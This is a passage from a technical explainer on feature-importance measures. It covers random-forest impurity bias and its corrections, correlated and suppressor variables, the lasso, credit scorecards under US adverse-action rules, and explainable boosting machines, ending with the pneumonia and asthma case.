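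Gain differs from MDI because it depends on what the earlier trees have already predicted. Once the model predicts a 95% chance of default for the four low earners, their first derivatives shrink to −0.05 each, and their group's term in the formula drops from 2 to about 0.03. A variable that the early trees use heavily can therefore account for most of the gain, leaving little for a similar variable first used in later trees.

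Split count is a cruder score that counts how many times the trees split on a variable. It can rank variables very differently from gain. If one variable is used in a single split with a gain of 10 and another in fifty splits with a gain of 2 each, the second has the higher split count and the higher total gain (100 against 10), but the first has the higher average gain, which XGBoost calls simply "gain". A chart of "XGBoost importance" therefore means little unless it is labelled with the score used. Split count also favours continuous variables, since a tree can split on income many times along a path but on a yes/no column only once.

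### Why variables with many thresholds score higher

The file number won its split by luck, and some columns have more chances to be lucky than others. Take the six applicants left after the income split, one of whom defaulted. A continuous column of random numbers isolates her if she has the highest or the lowest value, which has probability $2/6=1/3$. A column of coin flips isolates her only if she gets one result and the other five all get the opposite one:

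$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^6=\tfrac1{32}$$

With ten random continuous columns, the probability that at least one isolates her is 98%. With ten columns of coin flips it is 27%.

A continuous variable with $n$ distinct values allows $n-1$ thresholds. An unordered categorical variable with $K$ categories, such as occupation, allows $2^{K-1}-1$ ways to divide the categories into two groups. That is 1 for two categories, 7 for four, 511 for ten and 524,287 for twenty. The software keeps the best of all these candidates. This creates the same multiple-testing problem as in stepwise selection, repeated at every node.

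Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, measured the effect in 1,000 simulated datasets. Each had 120 rows, a yes/no outcome, one continuous variable and four categorical variables with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When none of the variables was related to the outcome, MDI was strongly biased towards the continuous variable and those with many categories, although a fair score would have rated all five equally.

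They then made the two-category variable informative, so that the outcome was "yes" for 30% of rows in one category and 70% in the other. Its average MDI rose only slightly, and MDI failed to identify it as the relevant variable.

A short calculation shows why such a strong effect can get such a low score. The starting impurity is 0.5. Splitting on the informative variable leaves two groups that each have an impurity of $2\times0.3\times0.7=0.42$, so its score is about 0.08. Each group now has a single value of that variable, so the tree can't split on it again. But the trees in this experiment kept growing, and splits on the four noise variables removed the remaining 0.42, giving those variables an average score of about 0.105 each.

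The bias also makes predictions worse, because a tree that splits on noise has fewer rows left for useful splits. In the same setting, the standard forest misclassified 40.3% of new rows. A forest that chose its variables without this bias misclassified 33.8%, and the best possible rule misclassifies 30%.

Strobl and colleagues found that the way forests sample rows is another source of bias. Each tree normally trains on a bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement, so some rows appear two or three times and others not at all. This duplication exaggerates chance patterns, especially for variables with many categories. In chi-squared tests on unrelated variables, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the original data, as they should be, but shifted towards zero in the bootstrap samples.

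MDI also depends on how common each category is. In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) simulated genetic variables that all had the same number of categories and no connection to the outcome. They found that a variable's MDI rose with the frequency of its rarer genetic variant. One likely reason is that a rare value is often missing from small nodes, so the variable can't split them. For example, a column that is "yes" for 5% of rows has the same value throughout a random group of six about 74% of the time.

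### What MDI estimates

Raskutti and colleagues listed the target of impurity importance as "unclear", but under restrictive conditions it has a precise answer. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, starts from an identity that holds for any regression tree:

$$\text{variance of the outcome}=\sum_j \text{MDI}(X_j)+\text{mean squared error on the training data}$$

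The sum of the MDI scores, divided by the variance, is therefore the tree's $R^2$ on its own training data. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues, 2025) extends this to single variables. It shows that a tree is equivalent to a linear regression on columns representing the tree's splits, and that a variable's MDI is the training $R^2$ of the part of the regression that uses the variable's splits.

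Scornet then asks how the total divides among the variables. If the variables are independent and continuous, and the outcome is a sum of one term per variable plus noise, each variable's MDI approaches the variance of its own term, provided the depth of the trees is limited and there is enough data. For example, if $Y=2X_1+X_2+\text{noise}$ and both variables are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each variable has variance $1/12$, so the scores approach $4/12$ and $1/12$. These scores are sensible, but their ratio is 4 to 1 when the weights are 2 to 1.

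The limit on depth is essential because a fully grown tree has no training error, so its scores add up to the whole variance of the outcome, including noise. Scornet concludes that nobody should compute MDI from fully grown trees. But Nembrini and colleagues note that classification forests typically grow trees until the final groups are pure, so much forest software does not meet this condition by default.

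Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, put a bound on the damage. If the irrelevant variables are independent of each other and of the relevant ones, their expected total MDI is at most

$$C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m}$$

where $d$ is the maximum depth, $m$ is the smallest number of rows allowed in a final group, $n$ is the number of rows, $p$ is the number of variables and $C$ is a constant. At a given depth, requiring 100 rows per final group instead of one makes the bound 100 times smaller. Very small trees have a cost too, since they may miss weak but real effects.

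Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just Add Noise* (a different Li), work out where the noise goes when some variables are continuous and others categorical. Their main example is

$$Y=X+Z+\varepsilon$$

where $X$ is continuous with a normal distribution, $Z$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. All three are independent and have variance 1. The best single threshold on $X$ removes $2/\pi\approx0.64$ of the variance, while splitting on $Z$ removes 1, so with enough data the tree splits on $Z$ first. After that, $Z$ is constant in both halves and can earn nothing more. The tree keeps growing until no variance is left, and it can only do so by splitting on $X$. So $X$ gets credit for its own variance and for the noise, 2 out of 3, while $Z$ gets 1 out of 3. The two variables contribute equally to the outcome, and more data does not correct the scores.

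They also prove that when no variable is related to the outcome, the probability that the first split uses a continuous variable approaches 1 as the dataset grows. The proof compares the best accidental improvement for each type of variable, multiplied by the number of rows. This quantity stays bounded for a categorical variable but grows without limit for a continuous one. The growth is only about as fast as $\log\log n$, which rises from 1.9 at a thousand rows to 2.6 at a million. The theorem therefore gives little information about the size of the bias in any particular dataset, which has to be estimated by simulation.

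Scornet's favourable result also requires that variables don't interact. In the earlier case where a loan's due dates must match the borrower's pay pattern, a first split on either variable doesn't reduce the impurity, and a second split, on the other variable, reduces it from 0.5 to 0. One tree may therefore give all the importance to the due dates and another all of it to the pay pattern. Averaging over many trees gives each variable about half, which is better than a filter score, which gives both zero. But because neither variable improves the first split, the software may split first on a noise column that reduces the impurity slightly by chance.

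Scornet finds a milder version of this when the outcome depends on the product of two variables. The scores that two equally valid trees give a variable can then differ by about 8% of the total explained variance, and the variable that a tree splits on second gets the larger score.

### Corrections for the bias

Li and colleagues rewrite MDI in a way that suggests a correction. When an applicant passes through a split, her group's average outcome changes from the parent node's average to the child node's. Let $f_j(x)$ be the sum of these changes over all the splits on variable $j$ that applicant $x$ passes through. With variance as the impurity, MDI for one tree is exactly the average of $f_j(x_i)\,y_i$ over the training rows. This is the covariance between $f_j(x)$ and the outcome, measured on the same rows that the software used to choose the splits.

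The correction computes this average on the out-of-bag rows, which the tree did not see. In the bank's tree, 1/6 of the higher earners defaulted, and the file number split them into a group with a default rate of 1 and a group with a rate of 0. So $f$ is $+5/6$ above the file-number threshold and $-1/6$ below it. Now take six new applicants with higher incomes, one of whom defaults, and suppose that one of the six has a file number above the threshold. Only the defaulter has $y=1$, so only her value of $f$ counts. She is the one above the threshold with probability 1/6, and the expected contribution is

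$$\tfrac16\times\tfrac56+\tfrac56\times\left(-\tfrac16\right)=0$$

Recomputing the fall in impurity on the new rows would not work. If the person above the threshold repaid, the impurity still falls slightly, from 0.278 to 0.267. A fall in impurity is never negative, so accidental falls add up on any data, whereas covariances can cancel out.

Conditional inference forests choose a variable before looking for a threshold. At each node, they test every variable for association with the outcome and choose the one with the smallest p-value. The test accounts for the number of categories, so a variable with twenty categories needs a stronger association than one with two to get the same p-value. Strobl and colleagues found that these forests used all five variables unrelated to the outcome equally often, but only when each tree was trained on a subsample drawn without replacement.

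Nembrini and colleagues give every variable a shuffled copy. At each node, the software draws candidates for the split from both the real columns and the copies. A split on a real column adds to that variable's score and a split on its copy subtracts from it, so a useless variable's score averages zero. On genetic data with 380,157 variables, the corrected forest took 536 seconds, compared with 439 seconds for the ordinary forest and about six hours for permutation importance. Because some of the corrected forest's splits use shuffled data, Nembrini and colleagues recommend growing a separate forest for prediction. The copies are weaker controls than knockoffs because shuffling destroys a column's correlation with the other variables.

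Li and Melikechi instead change the data by adding a tiny random number, between −0.0001 and 0.0001, to every value of each categorical column. This gives a yes/no column as many distinct values as a continuous one, but keeps the categories far enough apart that the tree can still separate them perfectly. In the example above, $X$ and $Z$ then get half the importance each. The scores of fully grown trees still add up to 3, so they still include the noise in the outcome, but the variables now share it equally.

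The table shows how well these scores separate relevant from irrelevant variables in two simulations. Each number is an AUC, which here means the probability that a randomly chosen relevant variable scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Random scores would give 0.5.

| Score | Li and colleagues | Li and Melikechi |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDI | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Covariance on out-of-bag rows | 0.76 | not tested |
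| Another out-of-bag correction, by Zhou and Hooker | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Shuffled copies | 0.56 | not tested |
| Noise added to categorical columns | not tested | 0.94 |

Li and colleagues used 1,000 rows and 50 variables with between 2 and 51 distinct values. They deliberately made the test as hard as possible for MDI by choosing the five relevant variables from the ten with the fewest values, which is why MDI did much worse than chance. Requiring at least 100 rows per final group raised ordinary MDI from 0.12 to 0.63, so limiting tree size gave most of the improvement that the best correction did. Recomputing impurity on out-of-bag rows reached only 0.18 with deep trees, as expected from the argument above. SHAP reached 0.55 on the same deep trees, so it appears to share some of the bias.

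The simulation by Li and Melikechi had 200 rows, 25 continuous variables and 25 yes/no variables, and five variables of each type were relevant. The ordinary forest often ranked all 25 continuous variables above all the yes/no ones. Even with a perfect order within each type, this ranking has an AUC of only 0.75, because each relevant yes/no variable ranks below the 20 irrelevant continuous ones. The figures in the table are for independent variables with straight-line effects. In the three other settings, adding noise raised the forest's AUC from 0.71–0.80 to 0.86–0.89. It did not help XGBoost, whose AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.84 in the first setting.

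Li and Melikechi also tested the method on real lending data, the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 borrowers, three continuous variables and 17 categorical ones. They added a shuffled copy of each variable and ran a selection procedure meant to keep the share of false selections to 10%. With ordinary MDI, the procedure selected an average of 6.7 of the 20 shuffled copies, always including all three continuous ones. After they added noise to the categorical columns, it selected none of them.

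One dataset covers 306 bladder cancer patients and has 425 variables, including cancer stage, which was already known to predict survival. Ordinary MDI gave cancer stage a median rank of 36 over 50 random seeds, and the middle half of its ranks ran from 15 to 67. Adding noise moved it to first place in nearly every run. The conditional inference forest, which did well in the simulations, gave it a median rank of 40.5, so removing the bias in how trees choose variables doesn't guarantee a better ranking on real data.

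Adding noise is the easiest of these corrections to apply because it works with existing software. It left prediction errors essentially unchanged on 51 datasets, but the method is new and the evidence comes from the preprint that proposes it. It also requires categories to be coded as integers. This imposes an arbitrary order on unordered categories such as occupation, and a single threshold can only separate lower codes from higher ones.

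### Correlated variables

None of these corrections shows which of several correlated variables matters. For example, the bank's two identical income columns are each chosen for about half the splits on income, so each gets about half the importance. Either could rank below a weaker variable that has no duplicate.

Positive correlation can also inflate scores. Scornet studies the outcome $Y=X_1+X_2+X_3+\text{noise}$, where all three variables range from 0 to 1 and $X_3$ is independent of the others. In the simplest correlated version, $X_1$ and $X_2$ always fall in the same half of the range but are otherwise independent, which gives them a correlation of 0.75. Splitting on $X_1$ at one half also separates high values of $X_2$ from low ones, and the improvement from both is added to the score of $X_1$.

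| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that splits on $X_1$ first | 0.271 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| Tree that splits on $X_2$ first | 0.021 | 0.271 | 0.083 |
| Average of the two | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.083 |

All three variables have a weight of 1. A single tree can give $X_1$ an importance score thirteen times that of $X_2$, or the reverse. Averaging over trees removes that difference, but $X_1$ and $X_2$ still score 75% higher than $X_3$ because they are correlated. If their effects had opposite signs, the correlation would lower their scores instead.

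A variable with no effect of its own can have the highest mean decrease in impurity (MDI). In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) generated 1,000 rows from $Y=X_1+X_2+\text{noise}$ and added three variables that do not appear in the formula. Each added variable had a correlation of 0.8 with every other variable, while $X_1$ and $X_2$ had a correlation of only 0.5 with each other. Over 1,000 repetitions, all three added variables had a higher average MDI than $X_1$ and $X_2$.

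The reason is that each extra variable is a better stand-in for the sum than either of its parts:

$$\text{corr}(X_3,\,X_1+X_2)=\frac{0.8+0.8}{\sqrt3}=0.92,\qquad \text{corr}(X_1,\,X_1+X_2)=\frac{1+0.5}{\sqrt3}=0.87$$

A tree splits on one variable at a time, so it starts with the variable that best stands in for the others. When Fröhlich and colleagues raised the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ to 0.8 as well, $X_1$ and $X_2$ again ranked highest. In a bank's data, the stand-in might be a summary column such as an outside credit score, which could outrank the debts and missed payments it summarizes.

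Out-of-bag data does not help here, because the association between $X_3$ and the outcome is real and also appears in new rows. $X_3$ has marginal relevance but no conditional relevance, and MDI does not separate the two. Fröhlich and colleagues propose reweighting the rows at each node to remove the candidate variable's correlation with the others. This reduces the effective amount of data, because some rows count much more than the rest. Stronger reweighting therefore gives better importance scores but less accurate predictions.

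### What MDI leaves out about a single decision

MDI is calculated from the training data, so it doesn't show whether the forest has learned anything that applies to new data. If the bank shuffled the outcomes of its ten applicants and regrew the tree until every group was pure, the scores would still add up to 0.5, and the software would still rescale them to add up to 1. The scores would look normal even though the tree would be useless. They also have no sign, so a high score for income doesn't show whether higher earners default more or less often.

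MDI also doesn't explain any one applicant's result. The bank's tree refuses someone who earns 22,000 at the first question, without using the file number, but for someone who earns 50,000, the file number decides the result. MDI assigns the file number one third of the importance in both cases.

Li and colleagues rewrite MDI using changes in group averages, which can also explain a single prediction if the bank keeps them separate for each applicant. Suppose the applicant who earns 50,000 has a file number above the threshold. The tree starts from a default rate of 0.5. The income split lowers it by 0.333 to 0.167, and the file-number split raises it by 0.833 to 1. The starting rate and these two changes add up exactly to the prediction, and they show that the tree refuses her because of a number the bank assigned at random.

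## Weights of linear and additive models as explanations

In a linear model, the output is a sum with one term per variable:

$$f(x)=w_0+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_px_p$$

A list of an applicant's terms therefore explains her score exactly, as in the bank's two-term formula. Additive models also have this property, but they replace each straight line $w_jx_j$ with a curve. In both kinds of model, an explanation that is exact about the score can still be misleading about borrowers.

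### From weights to points to reasons

Lenders often present a linear model as a scorecard, a table that gives points for each answer on an application. A typical scorecard comes from logistic regression, in which the sum is the log odds of repayment. Suppose the bank wants even odds to score 500 and every extra 20 points to double the odds. One unit of log odds is then worth $20/\ln 2=28.85$ points:

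$$\text{score}=500+28.85\times\text{log odds of repayment}$$

With an intercept of 2.08, everyone starts at $500+28.85\times2.08=560$. The other weights become points in the same way:

| Variable | Value | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | none | 0.69 | 20 |
| | one | 0 | 0 |
| | two or more | −1.04 | −30 |
| Income | under 30,000 | −0.35 | −10 |
| | 30,000 to 60,000 | 0 | 0 |
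| | over 60,000 | 0.52 | 15 |
| Time at address | under two years | −0.52 | −15 |
| | two years or more | 0.17 | 5 |
| Credit limit in use | over half | −0.35 | −10 |
| | half or less | 0.35 | 10 |

The bank approves anyone with at least 560 points, which means odds of 8 to 1 or better. One applicant has missed two payments, earns 26,000, moved house last year and uses 30% of her credit limit. Her score is $560-30-10-15+10=515$. That means odds of 1.68 to 1, or a 37% chance of default, so the bank refuses her.

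The points alone don't determine which terms count as the reasons, because the zero point of each variable is arbitrary. The bank could add 10 points to every income band and start everyone at 550. No score would change, but the applicant's income would no longer appear to lower her score. Identifying the reasons therefore requires comparing her with other applicants.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, describes two acceptable comparisons in its official interpretation of the lending rules, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender can look for the variables on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. With some invented averages, the two methods give:

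| Variable | Her points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −30 | 8 | 38 | 5 | 35 |
| Income | −10 | 5 | 15 | −6 | 4 |
| Time at address | −15 | −5 | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| Credit limit in use | 10 | 2 | −8 | 2 | −8 |

Missed payments are the main reason whether the bank compares her with all applicants or with those who just passed. The second reason is her income in the first comparison and her time at the address in the second. Both lists of reasons describe the same scorecard correctly.

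### The duty to give reasons in US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. Under the regulation, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, failure to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. According to the CFPB, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

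This requires the lender's reasons to be faithful to the scorecard. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But if the age of her car was a principal reason, the lender must tell her so, even if she doesn't see how it relates to creditworthiness. A list of impurity importances could not meet the requirement because it is the same for every applicant.

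In 2023, the CFPB issued guidance for lenders that use AI or complex models. Under this guidance, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), such lenders cannot rely on the regulation's sample checklist of reasons in many circumstances.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, and the changes took effect on 21 July, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002* says the new rule removed liability for neutral-looking practices with discriminatory effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, lists the same three major changes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity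 Act Protections*. None of them concerns the duty to give reasons for a refusal, which was still in the official interpretation in late August 2026.

### Units and overlapping variables

The size of a weight depends on the variable's units. The bank's earlier two-term formula gave income a weight of 0.4 per ten thousand dollars and missed payments a weight of −0.6. If the bank recorded income in single dollars, income's weight would be 0.00004, but every prediction would stay the same.

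A common fix is to multiply each weight by the variable's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 20,000 for income and 0.5 for missed payments, the standardized weights are $0.4\times2=0.8$ and $-0.6\times0.5=-0.3$, so income now looks more important. But these weights depend partly on the bank's customers. A bank whose customers all had similar incomes would get a smaller standardized weight for income from the same formula.

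Weight can also shift between overlapping variables with little or no effect on the predictions. If the bank has two identical income columns, the second from the tax office, weights of 0.4 and 0, 0.2 and 0.2, or 1.4 and −1.0 all give the same predictions. Someone who sees only the last pair might conclude that the bank penalizes people for the income they reported to the tax office.

When two columns are nearly identical, the data do favour one pair of weights, but only weakly. The variance of an estimated weight in ordinary least squares, which chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error, is

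$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w_j)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\operatorname{Var}(x_j)\,(1-R_j^2)}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $n$ is the number of rows, and $R_j^2$ is the share of the variation in $x_j$ that the other variables can predict. If two columns have a correlation of 0.99, $1-R_j^2$ is about 0.02, which makes the standard error seven times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. The sum of the two weights can still be estimated precisely, so the bank can trust the total effect of "income" but not how the model splits it between the columns.

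### Suppressor variables

A large, stable weight can also belong to a variable that has no association with the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two sensors that record brain activity. One sensor picks up the signal of interest plus noise, such as a heartbeat. The other picks up only the noise. Here are four readings:

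| Signal | Noise | $X_1$ (signal + noise) | $X_2$ (noise) | $X_1-X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The outcome is the signal. $X_2$ averages zero whether the signal is 1 or −1, so it has no marginal relevance. $X_1$ alone isn't much use either, because its sign matches the signal in only half the rows. But $X_1-X_2$ recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. A variable like $X_2$ is called a suppressor because the model uses it to cancel noise in another variable.

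The weight of −1 correctly describes the model and shows that $X_2$ is conditionally relevant. But it is a mistake to conclude from it that the second sensor picks up the signal. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut and removes the wrong tissue.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the outcome has a correlation of 0.83 with $X_1$ and 0.04 with $X_2$. The best linear combination reaches a correlation of 0.92, and it gives $X_2$ twice the weight of $X_1$. Keeping only the variables with the largest weights would therefore not remove the suppressor.

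Their remedy is to convert the weights into a pattern that shows how strongly the model's output appears in each variable:

$$a_j=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,f(x))}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))}$$

In the table, $f(x)$ equals the signal, which has a covariance of 1 with $X_1$ and 0 with $X_2$. The pattern is therefore $(1,0)$, which shows the surgeon where the signal is. But Haufe and colleagues also show that for ordinary least squares, the pattern amounts to the covariance of each variable separately with the outcome. The conversion therefore gives a filter score, which does not show that the model needs $X_2$.

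### How post-hoc methods treat suppressors

Inspecting the model after training often gives the suppressor credit too. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what a range of methods do in a slightly more general case. The outcome is 1 or −1, $X_1$ is the outcome plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$, and $X_2$ is pure noise with standard deviation $s_2$. The two noises have correlation $c$. The best linear rule has weights in the ratio

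$$w_1:w_2=1:-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

If $c=0.8$, $s_1^2=0.8$ and $s_2^2=0.5$, and the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, then $w_1=0.70$ and $w_2=-0.71$. Permutation importance is 1.91 for $X_1$ and 0.51 for $X_2$. SHAP, which averages a variable's contribution over the orders in which the variables could be added, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, also give $X_2$ a non-zero score. Counterfactual explanations, which are the smallest changes in the inputs that would reverse a decision, involve changing $X_2$ as well as $X_1$.

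The pattern conversion gives $X_2$ exactly zero. Two other methods do the same by comparing the model's average output across real rows with different values of $X_2$. Wilming and colleagues point out that all the methods that give zero use the correlations in the training data.

They treat credit for a suppressor as a failure, because they define an important variable as one that has a statistical association with the outcome. Under the functional notion of importance, the credit is correct. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the second sensor breaks needs a score that includes it, because the model would lose accuracy. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that scoring variables one at a time isn't sufficient either, and that an analyst needs to know the causal structure. In the sensor example, the signal and the noise both affect $X_1$. Once someone knows $X_1$, learning $X_2$ reveals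 how much of $X_1$ was signal.

More flexible models have the same problem. *cc-Shapley* notes that earlier work extended it to additive models, and *Feature salience* (2026) cites several studies that found it in non-linear settings. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) suggests that in photographs, parts of the background that show the lighting could act as suppressors. A network could use them to correct the brightness of the object it has to recognise, and a heat map would then highlight the background.

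In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend the pattern conversion to non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, approximates the model near one input with a linear model, then converts that linear model's weights into a pattern. It assigned less importance to suppressors than the other methods they tested on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of artificial images. They tuned the methods extensively on this benchmark, so it is still unclear how well PatternLocal works on ordinary data.

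### The lasso

The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced under that name in 1996, fits a linear model by minimizing the usual squared error plus a penalty on the sizes of the weights:

$$\frac1{2n}\sum_i\Big(y_i-\sum_j w_jx_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

The analyst chooses $\lambda$, often by cross-validation, but must first standardize the variables because the penalty depends on their units. The weight on income in dollars, for example, would be so small that it would add almost nothing to the penalty.

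To see why the penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, suppose a variable's weight is zero and we move it a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ away from zero. The penalty rises by $\lambda\varepsilon$, while the squared-error term can fall by about $|c|\varepsilon$, where $c$ is the covariance between the variable and the part of the outcome that the other variables leave unexplained. If $|c|$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the penalty rises more than the error falls, so the weight stays at zero. With uncorrelated, standardized variables, the lasso moves each least-squares weight towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping at zero if the weight reaches it. With $\lambda=0.2$, weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1 become 0.6, 0.1 and 0.

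Ridge regression, which penalizes $w_j^2$ instead, doesn't usually produce zero weights. The square of a tiny weight is so small that with almost any covariance, the weight reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

A zero weight therefore does not prove that a variable is irrelevant, because a weak but real effect can fall below $\lambda$. The surviving weights are too small on average. Cross-validation chooses the penalty that predicts best, which tends to be low enough to let in some noise variables.

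Even with unlimited data, the lasso finds the right variables only if the irrelevant ones don't resemble the relevant ones too closely. Suppose the analyst predicts an irrelevant variable from the relevant ones by linear regression and gets weights $b_k$. The requirement, which Peng Zhao and Bin Yu named the irrepresentable condition in 2006, is essentially

$$\Big|\sum_k b_k\,\operatorname{sign}(w_k)\Big|<1$$

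for every irrelevant variable, where $w_k$ are the true weights of the relevant ones. This condition fails in the simulation by Fröhlich and colleagues in which stand-in variables got the highest impurity importance. There $Y=X_1+X_2+\text{noise}$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.5, and a stand-in $X_3$ has a correlation of 0.8 with both:

$$b_1+b_2=\frac{0.8+0.8}{1+0.5}=1.07$$

One unit of weight on $X_3$ can replace 1.07 units spread over the real variables, so using $X_3$ reduces the penalty. If the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ rises to 0.8, the sum falls to 0.89 and the condition holds. The same change put $X_1$ and $X_2$ back at the top of the forest's ranking.

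The lasso also splits weight arbitrarily between identical columns. Weights of 0.4 and 0 on two copies of an income column have the same penalty as 0.2 and 0.2, so the split depends on the software. Many programs give all the weight to whichever column they update first. When the columns are nearly identical, which one stays is a matter of chance, as in stepwise selection. The elastic net adds a ridge penalty, which favours an equal split because $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$ is less than $0.4^2=0.16$.

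The lasso keeps suppressors unless the penalty is large. In the sensor example, dropping $X_2$ would leave the model with a noisy $X_1$. A short list of variables is easier to read, but each weight must still be interpreted like any other weight in a linear model.

### How an explainable boosting machine works

Straight lines are too simple for many relationships. In the earlier case where repayment depends on the distance between a borrower's age and 45, the best straight line is flat. A generalized additive model replaces each line with a curve $f_j$ that the software learns from the data. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, also include terms for some pairs of variables:

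$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\ne j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

The link function $g$ converts the average outcome into the scale of the sum. For yes/no outcomes it is usually the log odds.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds these curves from small decision trees. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) and *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describe the main steps:

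1. The software divides each variable's values into bins, which stay fixed during training.
2. It grows a shallow tree that uses only the first variable to predict the model's current errors, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that variable's curve.
3. It recomputes the errors, does the same for the next variable, and goes around all the variables many times.
4. It merges each variable's trees into a single table with one number per bin.

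To make a prediction, the software looks up one number for each term and adds them. It needs no trees at that stage.

*InterpretML* (2019), the paper on the software package that includes the EBM, explains that training uses a very low learning rate so that the order of the variables doesn't matter. If a dataset had two identical income columns and the software added each whole tree, the column it visited first would get all the credit. If it adds only 1% of each tree, the first column accounts for 1% of the error and the second for 1% of the remaining 99%. Their shares are in the ratio 1 to 0.99 in every round, so the first column ends up with 50.25% of the effect and the second with 49.75%.

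This makes the result reproducible, but the equal split still depends on the fitting procedure. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) notes that when variables are correlated, different procedures could reach similar accuracy with different curves. This is called concurvity, and it allows effects to be shifted between variables in more ways than linear overlap does. If the bank stores both age and the squared distance from 45, a U-shaped curve for age predicts as well as a straight line for the squared distance.

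The pair terms let an EBM represent interactions. Caruana and colleagues first fit the single-variable curves, then rank all possible pairs by how well they predict the remaining errors, and keep the best few. If a loan's due dates have to match the borrower's pay pattern, both single-variable curves would be flat, but the pair's whole effect would remain in the errors, where the software can find it.

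### Reading the curves

The software shifts each curve so that its average over the training data is zero. A value of 0.5 at some age then means people of that age have log odds 0.5 higher than they would with an average contribution from age. Total log odds of −2.2 correspond to a probability of about 10%, and adding 1 raises the probability to about 23%. Because the terms are centred, sorting one applicant's terms by size also gives the CFPB's comparison with the average of all applicants.

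Sorting terms by size is essential when there are many. Caruana and colleagues trained a model with 4,456 terms to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a predicted probability of 93%, the six largest terms were all for drugs, mostly cancer drugs and medicines given with them. Together they added 1.54 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7. A doctor can take in six terms, but Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that these don't fully explain the prediction.

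The software computes a global score for each term by averaging the term's absolute value over all rows. A strong effect in a small group of people therefore gets a low score. Copies of a variable also split the score, as they do with impurity importance. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features* (2025) extends the score to groups of variables, which would let the bank score all its income columns together.

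Some details of a curve may be due to chance. Caruana and colleagues trained their pneumonia model on 100 random resamples of the patients and drew error bars from the variation between the curves. Repeated training takes a lot of computing. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the sum of trees with a moving average, which lets them derive confidence intervals from statistical theory.

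### The asthma case

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a US project wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models they tried. But Caruana and colleagues recount that a less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the rule that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

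The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than the general population. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthmatic patients home would have denied them the care that made their risk low.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma column and retraining, but they worried that the networks might contain other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed, for instance one for pregnant women, who might also receive more aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression instead because, although it had learned the asthma pattern too, they could see the negative weight and change it.

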